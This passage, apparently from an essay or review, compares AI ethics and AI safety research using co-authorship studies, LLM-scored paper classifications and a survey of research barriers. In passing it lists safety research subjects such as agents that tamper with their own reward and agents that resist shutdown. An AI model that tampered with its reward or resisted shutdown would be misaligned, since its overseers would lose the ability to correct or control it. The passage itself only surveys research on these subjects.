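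These figures don't track careers. The network pools all six years, so someone who wrote four ethics papers and then switched to safety looks the same as someone who always did both. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints and forum posts, so a fairness researcher who moved to safety and now publishes on a laboratory's website would still count as working only on ethics. Causal inference researchers appear only if their papers are also about safety or ethics, so the study provides almost no evidence about the route that Bellot and Richens took. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that their figures describe social and institutional separation, and that ideas may still pass between people who never write together.

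### What the papers say about the other field

Ideas might pass through reading instead of collaboration, so it helps to look at the text of the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. In a revised version of their study, a language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. *Engagement* is how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions. *Integration* is how far it combines the concerns or methods of both fields in one framework. Counting 3 and 4 as high gives four modes:

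| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Low engagement** | Disengagement: 3,373 papers | Compartmentalised coexistence: 72 papers |
| **High engagement** | Radical confrontation: 32 papers | Critical bridging: 59 papers |

Nineteen papers had no full text online, so the table omits them. Confrontational papers reject the other field's framing, for example by arguing that fears about loss of control assume AI systems work better than they do. Bridging papers discuss the disagreements and build something useful to both fields.

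The remaining 95.4 per cent of papers are disengaged. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe this mode as a "deliberate refusal" to deal with the tensions between the fields, but the scores show only that the papers don't discuss them. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never refer to the other field. Often they have no reason to. For example, a paper on estimating error rates for small groups can be complete without discussing agents that resist shutdown.

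The scoring rules also give a low integration score to a paper that takes a technique from the other field without discussing that field's concerns. For example, the study of where GPT-2 stores facts adapted a method that Vig and colleagues had used to study gender bias, but it would count as disengaged unless it also discussed bias as an ethical problem. The measure would therefore miss much of the movement of tools between the fields.

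Only 26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers are confrontational, less than 1 per cent of the total, though the share is more than four times as high among ethics papers as among safety papers. The fields have clashed mostly in open letters, interviews and forum posts, which the collection leaves out. Safety papers are about twice as likely as ethics papers to fall into one of the two high-integration modes.

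The share of silent papers is more certain than the split among the rare modes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers and compared their scores with the model's. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found those reasons convincing, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62. The first figures are the better guide because the model's reasons had influenced the revised scores. Even if the model had missed half of the papers in the rare modes, more than 90 per cent of papers would still be silent.

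### Where the subjects overlap

Some subjects belong almost entirely to one field. In this collection, ethics papers cover people who can't appeal automated decisions, algorithms that manage workers, and the environmental costs of AI. Safety papers cover agents that tamper with their own reward, circuits inside neural networks, and what the world might look like after AGI.

Ethics and safety researchers both study how to explain what a model does, how benchmarks mislead, how systems behave when conditions change, and how to learn what people value. Their goals often differ. Ethics researchers who study explanations tend to ask whether a person refused a loan can understand the reason and act on it, whereas safety researchers want explanations that help them monitor and control the model. Ethics researchers may also ask whether a system stays fair when conditions change, while safety researchers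 may ask whether it still works.

Bridging papers, the ones that engage most with the other field, deal with values more often than disengaged papers do. About 31 per cent of them deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10 per cent of disengaged papers. None of the 59 bridging papers deals with resistance to attack, the subject of 20 per cent of disengaged papers.

Nearly half of the bridging papers discuss discrimination as a risk, a larger share than among disengaged papers. But methods for measuring or reducing unfairness appear in 18 to 25 per cent of the papers in each of the three rare modes, compared with 30 per cent of disengaged papers. The difference in methods wasn't statistically significant after Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh corrected for the number of comparisons. If it is real, researchers who write about both fields are more likely to mention fairness as a concern than to use the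 field's techniques, and someone who knows those techniques would have something to add.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used another language model to identify themes in the 163 papers outside the disengaged group. The most common theme, what an evaluation can prove, came up in about three-quarters of the papers from each field. Researchers in both fields complain that benchmarks don't measure what they are supposed to, as Jacobs and Wallach argued about fairness measures. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call a joint account of what evaluations can prove the largest opportunity for bridging the fields, though nobody independently checked the model's coding of themes.

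The ethics field is also divided between technical and social research. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) screened 235 papers from FAccT and AIES and reviewed the 43 that contributed to understanding the trustworthiness of AI systems. They found that this research often emphasises technical precision at the expense of social and ethical considerations. Because the 43 papers were chosen for discussing one concept, they can't represent the whole of both conferences. Still, a FAccT researcher who proves theorems about fairness may find a safety laboratory's methods more familiar than those of a colleague who interviews benefit claimants.

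### The divide among other barriers

Having few co-authors in the other field is one possible obstacle to crossing. Others are money, time, skills, credit, hiring and politics. The most direct evidence on several of these comes from *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. It recruited mainly from a 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which tries to bring the two communities together.

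They asked what had kept people from doing research with human participants, such as interviews, experiments or field studies. Why someone didn't change fields is a different question, but the answers still show what makes working across the divide difficult. The evaluations that Weidinger and colleagues wanted at the outer layers need such research, and ethics researchers have a longer tradition of interviews and participatory studies. Respondents rated each barrier from 0 (no effect) to 4 (a large effect). Lack of time had the highest average, 2.6. The table gives the averages for some of the others.

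| Barrier | Technical researchers | Sociotechnical researchers | All respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of funding | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Lack of participants | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.9 | 0.87 | 1.6 |
| Preference for existing data | 1.7 | 0.71 | 1.3 |
| Effect on publication | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.0 |
| Effect on career | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.93 |

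Lack of collaborators, the barrier closest to what Roytburg and Miller measured, matters less than money and time. Worries about careers and publication matter least. Compared with sociotechnical or governance researchers, technical researchers are clearly less sure how to study people and more inclined to use existing data, and they collaborate across disciplines significantly less often.

These averages come from people already in the field, with a mean of more than four years' experience. The survey therefore missed anyone whom a barrier kept out altogether. The effect on careers could still rank last even if fear for their careers had stopped many fairness researchers from taking up safety. Bo and colleagues also expect that the interviews attracted people who already favoured research with human participants.

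**Funding.** One interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at less than $1,000. Another lost a grant and had to abandon a study of how people interact with AI, which would have cost an estimated $300,000. Crossing is therefore cheaper for a fairness researcher who works on models and existing data than for one who studies people. Bo and colleagues say the wording of a grant can also discourage people from applying. They give OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project as examples of funding aimed at technical work on alignment. One interviewee who reviews grant applications had seen signs that funders were becoming more open to sociotechnical research.

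**Credit and supervision.** The averages are low, but some cases are severe. One doctoral student with sociotechnical interests described hiding them in what looked like an ordinary AI thesis, because the supervisor cared only about benchmarks and achieving AGI. A researcher in a theoretical group avoided human studies for fear that "people will think I am just here because I'm a woman". These problems affect junior researchers most, because they depend most on the people around them. They would also be hard to detect in a co-authorship network, because the student's papers would look like everyone else's in the group.

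A shared conference doesn't remove the divide by itself. Interviewees who valued the IASEAI meeting still thought it leaned towards safety, and one said that "the safety groups have money and presence". Another thought the attempts to connect the two sides hadn't quite worked that year. Roytburg and Miller, who published their study in the conference's proceedings, note that its call for papers put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They would like joint tracks that require technical researchers and social scientists to write together, with mixed panels of reviewers.

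Hiring requirements and politics can keep researchers from crossing, whoever their co-authors are. DeepMind asked for two years of AI research in its advertisement for a social scientist, which a sociologist who has only studied courts couldn't offer. Someone who wants to study bias at the UK's AI Security Institute has to change the question or go elsewhere. But a job advertisement doesn't show who applied or was turned away. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left funding and politics out of their analysis, though they suspect that these may be the main causes of confrontation.

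The barriers also affect one another, which makes it hard to say how much the divide contributes. A researcher who can't get a grant for joint work doesn't write the joint paper, so the network has one link fewer. The same link would be missing if the researcher had never met anyone in the other field, or had met them and disliked their ideas. As with Carey's sprinkler and grass, the observed pattern doesn't show what would happen if someone intervened. Arranging introductions should increase crossing if people lack them, but would do little if people lack interest.

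An experiment could help separate these explanations. Suppose 200 fairness researchers tell a funder they would like to try a safety project. The funder introduces 100 of them, chosen at random, to a safety researcher who works on a related problem, and two years later compares how many in each group have started a safety project. If the numbers are similar, a lack of introductions wasn't the main obstacle, and the funder could run the same test with grants.

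Until someone tries this, the interviews are the best clue to where introductions would help. One philosophically minded respondent wanted to work with experts on how people use AI and said that connecting the two groups "is not easy". Others had built their networks through student groups or by writing to strangers. The divide is probably an obstacle for people like these, who want to cross but have no senior colleague on the other side. It explains much less about Gebru, who knows the safety field well and objects to its aims and funders.
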